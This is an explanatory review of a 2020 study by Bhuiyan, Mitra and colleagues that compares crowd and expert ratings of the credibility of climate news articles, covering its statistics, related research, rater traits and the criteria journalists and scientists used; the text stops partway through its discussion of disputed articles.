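# Tanushree Mitra and colleagues on crowd ratings of news credibility and the criteria of experts

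## What the 2020 study asked and how it was run

Crowdsourced credibility assessment means asking many people without special expertise how credible a news article is, then combining their answers. Social media and search companies are interested in it because they carry far more articles than experts can read. By 2020 Facebook used outside groups to rate articles, including Climate Feedback, a community of scientists who review climate coverage. Articles that were rated poorly got a warning label or a lower place in users' feeds. Developers also want credibility ratings as training data for software. In an MIT OpenCourseWare exercise, students play the development team of a new social network and have to collect rated climate articles before they can study models that detect misinformation.

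TruthSquad, FactcheckEU and WikiTribune had already tried to let a wider public do the judging, but a small number of editors still had to add to the contributions or make the final decision, so the shortage of experts remained. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to learn when the judgments of non-experts match those of experts. They asked 49 journalism and media students and 26 freelancers to rate 50 articles about climate and the environment, and compared their ratings with those of three climate scientists and three journalists. When averaged over enough people, the ratings of both crowds put the articles in much the same order as the journalists' ratings did, but matched the scientists' order less closely.

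The full paper appeared in October 2020. An early version, *Investigating “Who” in the Crowdsourcing of News Credibility* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), was presented at a symposium on computation and journalism in March of that year. It uses the same raters and articles but lacks the analysis of the experts' reasons.

### Earlier work by Mitra and the Credibility Coalition

Tanushree Mitra, the last of the paper's four authors, is a computer scientist who moved from Virginia Tech to the University of Washington in 2020. According to the university's page *About Me*, Mitra is now an associate professor in its Information School. In a profile by Grass (2020), *Tanu Mitra adds to 'powerhouse' studying misinformation*, Mitra described an approach, unusual in the field, that typically starts with questions rooted in psychology and sociology.

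The 2020 study takes much of its method from *CREDBANK*, a project Mitra carried out as a doctoral student. Mitra and Gilbert (2015) tracked more than a billion tweets over 96 days. Software grouped the tweets into topics, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, picked out the topics that concerned real events. For each of the 1,049 resulting events, 30 workers read the tweets and chose a rating from "certainly inaccurate" to "certainly accurate".

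The figure of 30 came from a pilot. For 50 events, Mitra and Gilbert gathered 40 ratings from workers and three from reference librarians at their university, who served as the experts. They drew random subsets of one to 40 workers and measured how closely each subset's average matched the librarians'. The match improved as they added workers and levelled off at 30. Bhuiyan and colleagues used the same plan in 2020, with 50 items and three experts to a panel, but added a second panel from another profession. The librarians knew how to find information but had no special knowledge of Ebola or basketball, two of the subjects in the tweets. With a single panel, Mitra and Gilbert could not tell whether a different kind of expert would have given the crowd a different score.

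In the same year Mitra, C. J. Hutto and Gilbert published *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, which compared selecting and preparing workers before a task with correcting their answers afterwards. Workers counted people in photographs, scored the mood of tweets, found the odd word out in a list, and rated the credibility of tweets about world events. Some first had to pass a reading test, some practised on worked examples, and some could double their pay by matching the majority's answer. Screening and training raised the quality of the answers, and the bonus had the least effect. On the credibility task, preparation also gave better data than successive rounds of revision, though the difference was not statistically significant. The 2020 study also covers who the raters are and what they have to do, but it compares existing groups of people and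 kinds of article, whereas the 2015 work tested interventions.

The study also has roots in the Credibility Coalition, a community of journalists, researchers and technologists that wants common standards for judging online information. Meedan and Hacks/Hackers founded the coalition, which grew out of a conference in February 2017. Connie Moon Sehat, the study's third author, worked at Hacks/Hackers. Google and Facebook later helped pay for the coalition's research, as the trade site Journalism.co.uk reported in *The Credibility Coalition receives funding from Google, Facebook and Craig Newmark*. The money was for using thousands of articles to test which features people rely on when they judge what they read.

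The Coalition's first large product was a list of such features. *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) divided them into content signals, which an annotator can judge from the text alone, and context signals, which require checking outside sources or data about the article. Six trained annotators applied the list to 40 articles, according to the Credibility Coalition's *Research* page. Amy X. Zhang and Sehat worked on both this paper and the 2020 study. In the 2020 study, the main question for raters was instead about overall credibility, and four narrow credibility signals, such as whether a title is clickbait, were included only in a side experiment.

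### Credibility and factual accuracy

Scholars have defined credibility in terms of believability, fairness, accuracy, lack of bias and dozens of other concepts. One common definition, by Andrew Flanagin and Miriam Metzger, combines trustworthiness and expertise. Researchers also disagree about whether credibility is an objective property of a message or a judgment made by the person who receives it. Bhuiyan and colleagues treat it as a blend of the two. They have raters judge the article rather than its publisher or the medium that carries it, but the separation is incomplete because the raters could see where an article came from and readers often fail to distinguish message from source.

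Rating an article in this way differs from checking a fact. A fact-checker looks for evidence that a single claim is true or false. Much automated work also checks for falsehood, and *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) describes the main line of research, fake news detection, as predicting whether content contains false information. A credibility rating covers the whole article, including tone, choice of sources and missing context, which are neither true nor false. If an article reports a study's results correctly but leaves out that most specialists reject the study's method, every sentence would pass a fact-check, and a scientist might still give the article a 2. A credible source can also be wrong. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives the example of an honest expert with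 a clouded memory.

The authors chose the broader question because crowds have struggled with fact-checking, which takes research, and judging trustworthiness may be simpler and suit them better. But trustworthiness is partly subjective, so there are no definitive correct answers, and the study measures crowd raters against the opinions of experts. A crowd rater's "error" is the distance between their rating and an expert panel's average, so the same rating can be a small error by the journalists' standard and a large one by the scientists'.

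### The articles

In late 2018 the team used BuzzSumo, a tool that tracks how widely articles circulate on social media, to find the most popular English-language articles of the previous year on "climate change", "global warming", "environment" and "pollution". They picked 50 of the top results by hand so that the set would vary in outlet, in how much the articles relied on science, and in attitude to climate problems, from liberal to conservative. The articles came from 30 websites. The New York Times supplied five; Breitbart, the Daily Wire and the Guardian supplied four each; and some sites, such as expand-your-consciousness.com, supplied only one.

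Climate suited the study because specialists largely agree about the underlying facts while the public is divided. If scientists disagreed too, a gap between crowd and expert ratings might only reflect an unsettled question. The topic also produces a steady supply of news, some of it misleading, similar to what platforms send to fact-checkers. But the researchers expected conservative positions on climate to be associated with less credible information, and they warn that this pattern may not hold for other topics. The 50 popular articles were also hand-picked for variety, so they can show that kinds of article differ, but they are not a random sample of what people read.

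The three journalists also sorted the articles by genre. At least two of them agreed on 48 of the 50: 32 news reports, 8 opinion pieces and 8 analyses, in which a specialist closely examines a complex event. The symposium paper lists 30 news articles, but its total is also 48, which requires 32. The team took political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news outlets on a left-to-right scale. After they merged its seven categories into three, 6 articles came from left-leaning outlets, 24 from the centre and 15 from the right. The site had no entry for the sources of the other 5.

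### The raters and their task

The students came through the Credibility Coalition's network of journalism schools and nonprofits. Most were in higher education in the United States, and they tended to be liberal, so the Coalition also recruited through campus Republican clubs. The freelancers came from the freelancing website Upwork. The team accepted US residents in order of application until too many were liberal, then turned further liberals away to make room for conservatives. Neither crowd is a cross-section of the public, because the students had chosen to study media and the freelancers make their living online.

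Contacts at Climate Feedback, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Academy of Sciences referred the three scientists. All hold doctorates in climate-related fields, two in oceanography and atmospheric science and one in a field that combines environment and economics. The researchers found the three journalists through personal networks. Each had at least seven years of professional experience, two at major national newspapers and one in network television or radio. None was a science journalist. The panels therefore contrast sharply, and the choice resembles many newsrooms, where general reporters cover science, but the study doesn't show how a specialist climate reporter would have rated the same articles. The panels are also very small, so if one member changes a rating by three points, the panel's average moves by one point.

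Everyone read all 50 articles in Check, an annotation tool from Meedan, and rated the credibility of each from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Crowd raters first answered questions about their background and signed a code of conduct that committed them to accuracy and diligence. They then had seven to ten days to finish, and were advised to spend no more than 10 to 15 minutes on each article, or about ten hours in total. They received a fixed fee. The researchers kept the questionnaire short because they had large-scale rating in mind. As a result, the ratings reflect careful reading but little independent research.

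The 81 raters each rated all 50 articles, producing 4,050 ratings, of which 3,750 came from the crowd and 300 from experts. The statistical models of crowd error use all but three of the crowd ratings. The experts could add a written reason for each rating and did so for 147 of them, 82 by scientists and 65 by journalists. The researchers later sorted these reasons into eight categories of expert criteria. The ratings are public, without the raters' names, as the dataset *Credibility Factors 2020* (2020), under a licence that allows non-commercial use.

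### The research questions and the two statistics

Bhuiyan and colleagues asked four questions. How do ordinary people's ratings compare with experts' ratings? Do a rater's age, education, gender and politics make a difference? Does it matter whether an article is news, opinion or analysis, and which way its publisher leans politically? And what do scientists and journalists each look for when deciding whether an article is credible? The symposium paper covered only the first three questions.

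Most of the answers depend on two statistics, which four imaginary articles can illustrate. Each column of the table gives one group's average ratings.

| Article | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, measures how similarly two groups rank the articles. It runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. When there are no ties, the formula is rho = 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of articles and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. X and Y both rank the articles in the order A, B, C, D, so S is 0 and rho is 1, even though Y rates every article one point higher. X and Z have the same average, but Z swaps C and D. Each of those articles moves by one rank, so S is 2 and rho is 1 - 12/60, or 0.8.

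A high rho is therefore enough for a platform that only ranks articles by quality, but not for one that attaches a warning to everything rated below 2.5, because both C and D would get a warning under X and only D would under Y.

The study uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure inter-rater reliability, which is the agreement among members of a single group. The formula is alpha = 1 - Do/De, where Do is the disagreement between ratings of the same article and De is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to articles at random. Suppose columns X and Y are the ratings of two people in one group. They differ by 1 on every article, so Do is 1 in the version of alpha that squares differences. De is the average squared difference between all pairs of the eight ratings, regardless of article, which is about 3.43. Alpha is then 1 - 1/3.43, or about 0.71. It is below 1 even though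 the two people rank the articles identically, because one of them is stricter.

The study computes alpha from individual ratings and rho between groups from their average ratings, so a crowd can have a low alpha and a high rho. If some members rate an article too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel in the average. But if most of them are missing the same fact, such as that specialists have refuted the study an article reports, they will tend to err in the same direction, and adding more raters of the same kind will not correct the error.

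## How many raters are needed, and which raters

Members of the two crowds disagreed with one another much more than the experts did. Bhuiyan and colleagues report these figures for each group over all 50 articles:

| Group | Raters | Alpha | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 49 | 0.44 | 3.49 | 1.32 |
| Upwork freelancers | 26 | 0.48 | 3.34 | 1.33 |
| Scientists | 3 | 0.75 | 3.21 | 1.27 |
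| Journalists | 3 | 0.83 | 3.60 | 1.42 |

The scientists rated the articles most strictly and the journalists most generously, with both crowds in between. Although the freelancers' average rating was closer to the scientists' than to the journalists', they ranked the articles more like the journalists did.

The researchers also correlated each expert's ratings with those of the other two on the panel. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.80 for the journalists. They were 0.72 for two of the scientists and 0.62 for the third, whose background is in social science and environmental studies.

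### The match at different crowd sizes

To find out how many crowd raters are enough, the researchers drew random groups from each crowd, much as Mitra and Gilbert had done for CREDBANK. They computed the rank correlation between a group's average ratings and an expert panel's 100 times for each group size from 1 to 25 and took the mean. With 15 raters the correlations were:

| Crowd | With journalists | With scientists |
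|---|---|---|
| 15 students | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 15 freelancers | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The two expert panels correlated with each other at 0.77. The curves flatten beyond 15 raters, and the crowds matched the scientists no better with 25 raters than with 15. The authors give the correlation with journalists as 0.9 for either crowd in the paper's introduction, which is about right for the freelancers but high for the students. In the symposium version, Bhuiyan and colleagues say the plateau starts at 10 to 15 raters.

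The two crowds agreed closely once their ratings were averaged. One student and one freelancer correlated at only about 0.4, but the averages of 15 students and 15 freelancers correlated at 0.9. Across all group sizes, the freelancers matched the journalists slightly better than the students did, by a statistically significant 0.04. The corresponding gap in matching the scientists was 0.02 and not significant. The researchers then matched the freelancers with students of similar gender, age, education and politics, which left 21 different students, and the results changed little. Studying journalism therefore gave no visible advantage on this task, although the researchers note that people who freelance online are probably practised at reading the web too.

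Resampling varies the crowd raters but keeps the same articles and experts, so it understates the uncertainty. With 50 articles, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.55 to 0.83. The gap between journalists and scientists is more certain than that range suggests, because both correlations come from the same articles and the same crowd. By a standard test for overlapping correlations, a difference of 0.15 is about three standard errors from zero. The authors also report a power analysis that gives a required sample of 29, which they describe as a number of raters. But the sample in a correlation across articles is the articles, so the calculation supports using 50 articles and has no bearing on the size of the crowd.

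### Why more raters stop helping

The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it, gives an approximate explanation of the plateau. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of n similar raters is

r_n = nr / (1 + (n - 1)r).

Reliability here means the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of that size. With the students' alpha of 0.44 as r, the formula gives:

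| Students | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.95 |

The first four extra students add 0.36, and the ten after the fifteenth add only 0.03.

Reliability also limits how well a crowd can match a panel. If two groups judge articles the same way except for random noise, their averages should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For three scientists with an alpha of 0.75, the formula gives a reliability of 0.90. If noise were the only difference, 15 students would correlate with them at √(0.92 × 0.90), or about 0.91, but the students reached only 0.71. Even an unlimited number of students would raise that figure to only about 0.74. The rest of the gap is a difference in judgment that the students share. It arises partly because scientists can check an article's evidence against what they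 know of the field.

The same arithmetic predicts a correlation of 0.46 between one student and one freelancer, and 0.93 between 15 of each. The observed values were about 0.4 and 0.9, so the approximation is reasonable, and the two crowds seem to judge articles in nearly the same way. Noise would limit the crowds' correlation with the journalists to about 0.93, close to the 0.85 and 0.89 they reached. The two expert panels could have reached 0.92 with each other but reached only 0.77, so they too differ by more than noise. Because consistently strict raters lower alpha but not a rank correlation, the true ceiling may be somewhat higher, which would widen the gap with the scientists.

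### Other tasks need other numbers

Fifteen is a result for these raters and this task. Mitra and Gilbert's pilot for CREDBANK had levelled off at 30. The formula can be turned round to give the number of raters for a target reliability R:

n = R(1 - r) / (r(1 - R)).

A small change in how well single raters agree can greatly change the number needed. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, re-ran two earlier experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers had judged the truth of public statements, mostly by American politicians, with poor results. The workers' alphas were 0.089 and 0.040. At those levels, the formula gives about 118 and 276 workers per statement to reach the 0.92 that 15 students reach. In the new version alpha rose to 0.219, which lowers the number to about 41.

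La Barbera and colleagues recruited workers through Prolific, a platform with a better reputation for data quality, and cut each worker's load from 11 statements to eight. They dropped three reasoning tests, chose recent statements, and split the form into steps so that workers searched for evidence before rating. Ten people judged each of 120 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. After the researchers reduced the scale to true or false, the crowd's average agreed with PolitiFact on 81.7% of statements, compared with 57.1% and 58.0% in the earlier experiments. Because everything changed at once, the study can't show which change mattered. The researchers suspect that the choice of workers mattered more than the design of the task, but they call for further experiments to confirm this. Agreement with the experts levelled off at eight to ten raters, but the study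 collected only ten ratings per statement, so it couldn't detect any gain from adding more.

The value of r depends on the task, but a team can estimate it with a pilot before paying for a full round of ratings. *PainterBench* (2026), a creativity test for language models that relies on ratings of drawings, plans to estimate r from ratings of a pilot batch of 30 drawings. It will then use the formula to find the smallest number of ratings per drawing that gives a reliability of at least 0.75, up to a limit of 25. A pilot for credibility ratings would also need a few experts, because the crowd's reliability alone cannot reveal an error that its members share.

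Anyone who wants to know whether raters are split, and not just their average rating, needs a separate estimate of how many raters to use. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines how many annotators it takes to measure polarization and finds little improvement after about 20 per item. Some uncertainty remained however many annotators took part.

Much smaller crowds may be enough to rate headlines. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected, largely because they looked false or were spreading widely. They recruited 1,128 workers on Mechanical Turk. Half saw only each article's headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher. Each worker rated 20 articles on seven scales, such as accuracy and lack of bias, and the researchers averaged the seven answers. Three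 professional fact-checkers read every article in full and researched its main claim.

In the study by Allen and colleagues, the ratings of two fact-checkers correlated at 0.62 on average. When workers could see the publisher, the average rating from eight of them, half Democrats and half Republicans, correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than that between two fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues conclude that small crowds can match the performance of fact-checkers.

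That benchmark is lenient because it compares individual experts, whose ratings are noisy, whereas averaging has removed much of the noise from the crowd's and the panel's ratings. Bhuiyan and colleagues make a similar comparison when they observe that the crowds' correlation with the scientists falls within the range for individual experts. A stricter benchmark is how closely a second panel's average matches the first's. Allen and colleagues had four professional journalists check the same articles, and the journalists' average correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.81, well above the 0.66 for the 22 workers. In the 2020 study, however, the crowds matched the journalists better than the panel of scientists did.

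Allen and colleagues cite the 2020 study as an example of lay ratings that correlate highly with those of experts, on a topic where specialists agree. That description fits the crowds' match with the journalists better than their match with the scientists. Allen and colleagues also argue that when researchers pick the items, a crowd's success depends on how easy those items are. This is a fair criticism of the 2020 study, which used 50 hand-picked articles. Allen and colleagues' own set has a related weakness, because they could not inspect how Facebook had chosen the articles.

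### What the ratings cost

Bhuiyan and colleagues paid each crowd rater $150 and each expert $300 to rate 50 articles, or $3 and $6 a rating. Fifteen crowd raters cost $45 an article, and three experts cost $18. Six crowd raters would also have cost $18, but their reliability would have been just over 0.8 by the Spearman-Brown formula, compared with 0.90 for the three scientists.

At these rates a crowd is no cheaper than experts, but it is easier to recruit. A platform can hire thousands of freelancers, but there are few climate scientists, and they have other work. A fee high enough to recruit three of them for one research project may not be high enough to recruit as many as a platform would need to rate news every day.

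Crowd ratings are cheap when the task is short. Allen and colleagues' workers spent an average of 35.7 seconds on an article and earned $0.15 a minute, so ten ratings cost about $0.90. La Barbera and colleagues paid each worker about $3.60 to rate eight statements, two of which were attention checks, so ten ratings of one statement cost about $6 before fees. The raters in the 2020 study read whole articles, which takes much longer. Headline ratings cost much less, but a rater who sees only a headline cannot notice missing context or weak sources in the article.

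### Politics, education, gender and age

If some people match the experts better than others, someone collecting ratings could hire more of them and perhaps need a smaller crowd. Bhuiyan and colleagues used linear regressions to look for these differences. The regressions estimate how a rater's error changes with each personal trait while holding the other traits constant. The table gives the coefficients for both crowds combined. A positive coefficient means a larger error than the reference group's.

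| Trait (reference group) | Error against scientists | Error against journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Republican (Democrat) | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Independent (Democrat) | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Other politics (Democrat) | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Four-year, community or vocational college (graduate degree) | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| High school or some college (graduate degree) | -0.03, not significant | -0.05 |
| Male (female) | -0.03 | -0.03 |
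| Aged 26-30 (18-25) | -0.06 | -0.06 |

These differences are small. If the unit is one point on the five-point scale, Republicans' ratings were about a tenth of a point further from the experts' average than Democrats' ratings were. The authors also report Cohen's f², which divides the share of variation that a trait explains by the share that the whole model leaves unexplained. By convention, 0.02 is small and 0.15 is medium, and no trait in any of the six models exceeds 0.03. In the combined model for scientists, politics has an f² of 0.02, so it explains less than 2% of the variation in error.

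In the introduction, the authors write that raters with less education disagreed more with experts, and they make a similar claim in the symposium version. The regressions do not support this. Raters who had finished college agreed with the experts less than those with graduate degrees did, but raters with only high school or some college agreed no less, and they agreed slightly more with the journalists. The authors suggest that many in this lowest group were students still taking a journalism or media course. If so, the category partly measures what people were studying. The group's slight advantage also appears only when the two crowds are combined, and the coefficient within each crowd is close to zero.

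The significance tests also overstate the evidence. The regressions use 3,747 ratings from only 75 people, and a person's politics or gender is the same in all 50 of their ratings. An ordinary regression treats every rating as independent. If, for illustration, the errors in one person's ratings had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The difference between Republicans and Democrats would still be significant, at about four standard errors. The differences for education, gender and age would fall below the usual threshold of two standard errors.

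Tests on other data show the same problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares simulations that track each rater's habits across items with simulations that do not. Tracking these habits raised the p-values and the number of raters required. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings.

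The partisan topic is another reason for caution, as the authors acknowledge. A far larger body of evidence supports the finding on politics but not those on education and gender. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged headlines true or false. Democrats told true from false better than Republicans did, and older people did better than younger ones. Neither education nor gender had a credible effect on that ability, but more educated people were more likely to call headlines true in general, and women were more likely to call them false. Analytical thinking, which the 2020 study did not measure, had a larger effect than any of the demographic traits. Judging a headline true or false is a narrower task than rating an article's credibility, but a sample this large is much better suited than 75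 raters to finding small differences between groups.

### Selecting raters by background

Bhuiyan and colleagues propose that designers filter raters at recruitment and then train those they accept. They think a crowd chosen to suit the task might need fewer than 15 members, and they mention excluding certain education levels as one option. They warn that a filter can bias the whole system, and that it may be undesirable to favour one gender even if its members err less. They did not test a filtered crowd, and their regressions model individuals' errors, not the error of a crowd's average.

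Allen and colleagues did test the idea, forming crowds of 26 from Democrats only, from people with above-average political knowledge, and from people who did well on a test of analytical thinking. Each crowd agreed with the fact-checkers better than its opposite did, but none did significantly better than an unfiltered crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Weaker raters do little harm in a crowd of that size because their errors tend to cancel. Selection did save money, because a crowd of better raters needed only about half as many people to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

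La Barbera and colleagues also found that a mixed crowd was more accurate than any one political group. The whole crowd judged 81.7% of statements correctly, compared with about 76% for both Democrats and independents and 65% for Republicans. The researchers credit the variety of backgrounds, but size may explain part of the difference, because only ten people rated each statement and each political group had even fewer raters.

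Filtering raters by party would also expose a platform to accusations of bias. Allen and colleagues cite a finding that 70% of Republicans consider fact-checkers biased, and they value a balanced crowd partly because nobody can accuse it of leaning to one side. For the same reason, they chose not to pay workers for agreeing with the fact-checkers. A crowd of Democrats would cost less for the same level of agreement, but it would lack this protection. It would also be unlikely to close the gap with the scientists, since being a Democrat doesn't give a rater knowledge of the research that an article describes.

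## Which articles and which experts: why journalists and scientists disagree

The choice of articles also affects how well a crowd matches experts. Bhuiyan and colleagues split their 50 articles by genre and by the political leaning of the outlet. For each kind of article, they drew 25 raters from a crowd and correlated the raters' average ratings with each expert panel's, repeating this 100 times.

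Both crowds came closest to both panels on opinion pieces and on articles from left-leaning outlets. On news reports, only their match with the scientists weakened. On analyses, the groups generally agreed less. On articles from centrist outlets, the crowds' ratings correlated significantly with the journalists' but not with the scientists', and the two panels disagreed with each other. On articles from right-leaning outlets, the crowds agreed closely with each other but less with the experts.

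### How far the results by article type carry

The table gives the number of articles of each kind, the smallest rank correlation that would be statistically significant with that number, and each group's alpha.

| Articles | Number | Smallest significant rho | Students | Freelancers | Scientists | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 8 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Analysis | 8 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
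| News | 32 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Left | 6 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Centre | 24 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Right | 15 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| All | 50 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The researchers plotted a correlation only if it was significant in more than 70 of the 100 draws. With six articles from left-leaning outlets, a correlation had to reach about 0.89 in most draws to be plotted, while one for the 24 articles from centrist outlets could be plotted at less than half that level. The difference between the two kinds of outlet is also uncertain. If a crowd's ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.9 on the left-leaning articles and at 0.4 on the centrist ones, the gap would be only about 1.7 standard errors. The researchers ask readers to keep the small and uneven numbers of articles in mind.

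Within both crowds, raters agreed more on left-leaning and right-leaning outlets than on centrist ones. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest that raters used an outlet's leaning as a shortcut, because in the United States it is a good indication of whether a publication accepts climate change. The alphas offer some further support, since every group agreed more over all 50 articles than within any one leaning, so part of the overall agreement comes from distinguishing between kinds of outlet. But the scientists show this pattern most clearly, with an alpha of 0.75 overall and at most 0.33 within a leaning, and their written reasons mostly concern what an article contains. Careful readers would produce the same pattern if the right-leaning articles really were less sound.

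The low alphas for centrist outlets may also reflect how similar those articles were. If the articles in a group are about equally credible, little disagreement is expected by chance, so alpha falls even though raters differ no more than usual. If the students disagreed just as much about each article, but the standard deviation of their ratings fell from 1.32 for all articles to about 1.04 for centrist outlets, their alpha would drop from 0.44 to 0.10. This explanation is especially plausible for the journalists, who gave centrist outlets uniformly high ratings.

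Noise explains some of the results on centrist outlets, but not all. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three journalists with an alpha of 0.14 has a reliability of only about 0.32, against 0.59 for the scientists. Two panels this noisy would correlate at about 0.44 even if they judged articles the same way, which is barely above the threshold of 0.41. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the two panels really disagree on centrist outlets. For the crowds, noise would have limited the correlation to about 0.5 with the journalists and nearly 0.7 with the scientists. Yet the crowds matched only the journalists, so noise in the expert panels cannot explain that result.

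The symposium version compares the level of the ratings instead of their order. For centrist outlets, Bhuiyan and colleagues found no significant difference between the freelancers' ratings and the scientists'. The freelancers were about as strict as the scientists, but they did not rank the articles in the same order. For left-leaning outlets, neither crowd's ratings differed significantly from either panel's. This is also weak evidence of agreement, because each panel contributed only 18 ratings of the six articles from these outlets.

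Confusion about genre does not seem to have caused the differences. Mitra and colleagues cite research in which most Americans did only slightly better than chance at telling factual statements from opinions in the news. When the researchers asked the crowds to label each article as news or opinion, individuals often disagreed, with alphas of 0.43 for the students and 0.49 for the freelancers. Yet the majority in each crowd chose the journalists' label every time. The crowds labelled most of the analyses as news.

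### Crowds disagree more where experts do

For each article, Bhuiyan and colleagues compared the gap between the two panels' average ratings with the spread of each crowd's ratings. Among the freelancers, the spread rose almost linearly as the gap widened. Among the students, it rose at first, then fell for the articles with the largest gaps. The same articles tended to divide both crowds, and the standard deviations of their ratings had a correlation of 0.59.

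The five-point scale may explain part of this pattern. When nearly everyone thinks an article is excellent, the ratings cluster at 5 and no group can disagree much. An article that divides the panels is likely to be rated nearer the middle, where a crowd's ratings can spread in both directions. The pattern therefore doesn't show that crowd raters noticed the problems that divided the experts.

### The experts' eight criteria

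To find out why the panels differed, the researchers analysed the 147 reasons the experts had written. One author read them and drew up 38 codes, each a specific reason for a higher or lower rating. All four authors then discussed the codes, split or merged some, and grouped the final 43 into eight categories.

| Category | Reasons for a higher rating | Reasons for a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts | Errors, misleading headlines or images, hyperbole, selective use of facts |
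| Impartiality | Neutral tone, both sides of a debate, a point against the author's own side | Partisan language, one side only, a position that fits a known bias |
| Completeness of Coverage | Context, depth | Missing context, cursory treatment |
| Originality and Insight | Informed discussion of implications | No original reporting, little analysis, poor interpretation |
| Credible Evidence/Grounding | Credible sources, expert quotes, sound studies, data | No citations or expert quotes, weak studies, debunked claims |
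| Publication Reputation | Well-known outlet, expert author | Unknown, low-quality or biased outlet |
| Professionalized Practices and Standards | Clear dateline, labelled opinion, professional writing | Missing dateline, poor editing, unprofessional language |
| Website Aesthetic | None | Poor font or layout |

The researchers gave one expert's note five codes in four categories. In it, the expert complained that a story quoted no independent scientists and didn't mention that the study it covered had failed to account for recent volcanic activity. The expert also called the headline misleading, because it stressed that global warming had not accelerated for 23 years, too short a period to expect any acceleration. The expert also linked to Climate Feedback's published review of the story, so at least one reason drew on an assessment that other scientists had already made.

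The experts mentioned accuracy and publication reputation 48 times each, evidence 45 times and impartiality 44 times, but journalists and scientists favoured different criteria. The journalists cited publication reputation far more than anything else. They were also more likely than the scientists to mention professional standards and appearance, and one objected to a "serial killer font". The scientists cited evidence most, along with impartiality and accuracy, and sometimes relied on their knowledge of the field. One scientist, who studied satellite imagery, recognised that the research behind an article was poor and had been repeatedly debunked.

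Both groups used impartiality as a criterion, but the scientists mainly meant a neutral tone, while the journalists more often meant coverage of both sides. One journalist marked a story down because it included no contrarian views. When specialists largely agree, adding such a view may make a story more balanced by a journalist's standard but give readers a less accurate picture of the science.

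The researchers then used regressions to estimate how the ratings varied with the reasons. In the table, standard errors are in brackets and asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

| Reason given | Scientists | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Good reputation | +0.18 (0.67) | +0.78 (0.34)* |
| Complete coverage | +0.75 (0.32)* | +0.38 (0.39) |
| Good evidence | +0.57 (0.28)* | +0.13 (0.42) |
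| Missing or weak evidence | -0.99 (0.26)* | -0.71 (0.87) |
| Inaccuracy | -0.74 (0.20)* | -0.71 (0.57) |
| Lack of impartiality | -0.81 (0.23)* | -0.71 (0.51) |
| Lack of originality or insight | -1.01 (0.40)* | -0.53 (0.54) |
| Share of variance explained | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Journalists' ratings were 0.78 points higher on average when they mentioned an outlet's good reputation, other reasons being equal. Scientists' ratings were 0.99 points lower when they mentioned missing or weak evidence. Mitra and colleagues conclude that scientists weigh several criteria while journalists concentrate on reputation.

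The coefficients support only part of that conclusion. Inaccuracy is associated with a drop of 0.74 points for scientists and 0.71 for journalists. Only the scientists' figure is statistically significant, because its standard error is much smaller. The two panels' coefficients for reputation are also less than one standard error apart. The regressions therefore don't show that a journalist who spots an error cares less about it than a scientist does. How often each panel mentioned each criterion is better evidence of a difference.

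The explained variance needs similar care. The eight categories allow 15 factors, since Website Aesthetic has only negative codes. If the journalists' model included all 15, they would explain about 23% of the variance in 65 ratings by chance, not far below the observed 30%. For the scientists, the chance figure would be about 19%, compared with an observed 55%. The scientists' written reasons account for their ratings fairly well, but the journalists' reasons reveal little about why one article got a 5 and another a 3. The experts may also have chosen to write reasons more often for articles that struck them as unusual.

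### Three disputed articles

The more the scientists and journalists disagreed about an article, the more the scientists cited accuracy and the journalists cited reputation and professional standards. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe some of these articles.

The Daily Wire, a right-leaning outlet with a mixed record for factual reporting, published an article about an academic study. Scientists rated the article 1.67 points higher on average than journalists did. One scientist gave it a 3 and called it reasonable reporting on a study that had some problems. The journalists objected that it contained no original reporting, and one wrote that the site's earlier content undermined its credibility. The scientists assessed the account of the study, while the journalists put more weight on who published it and how.

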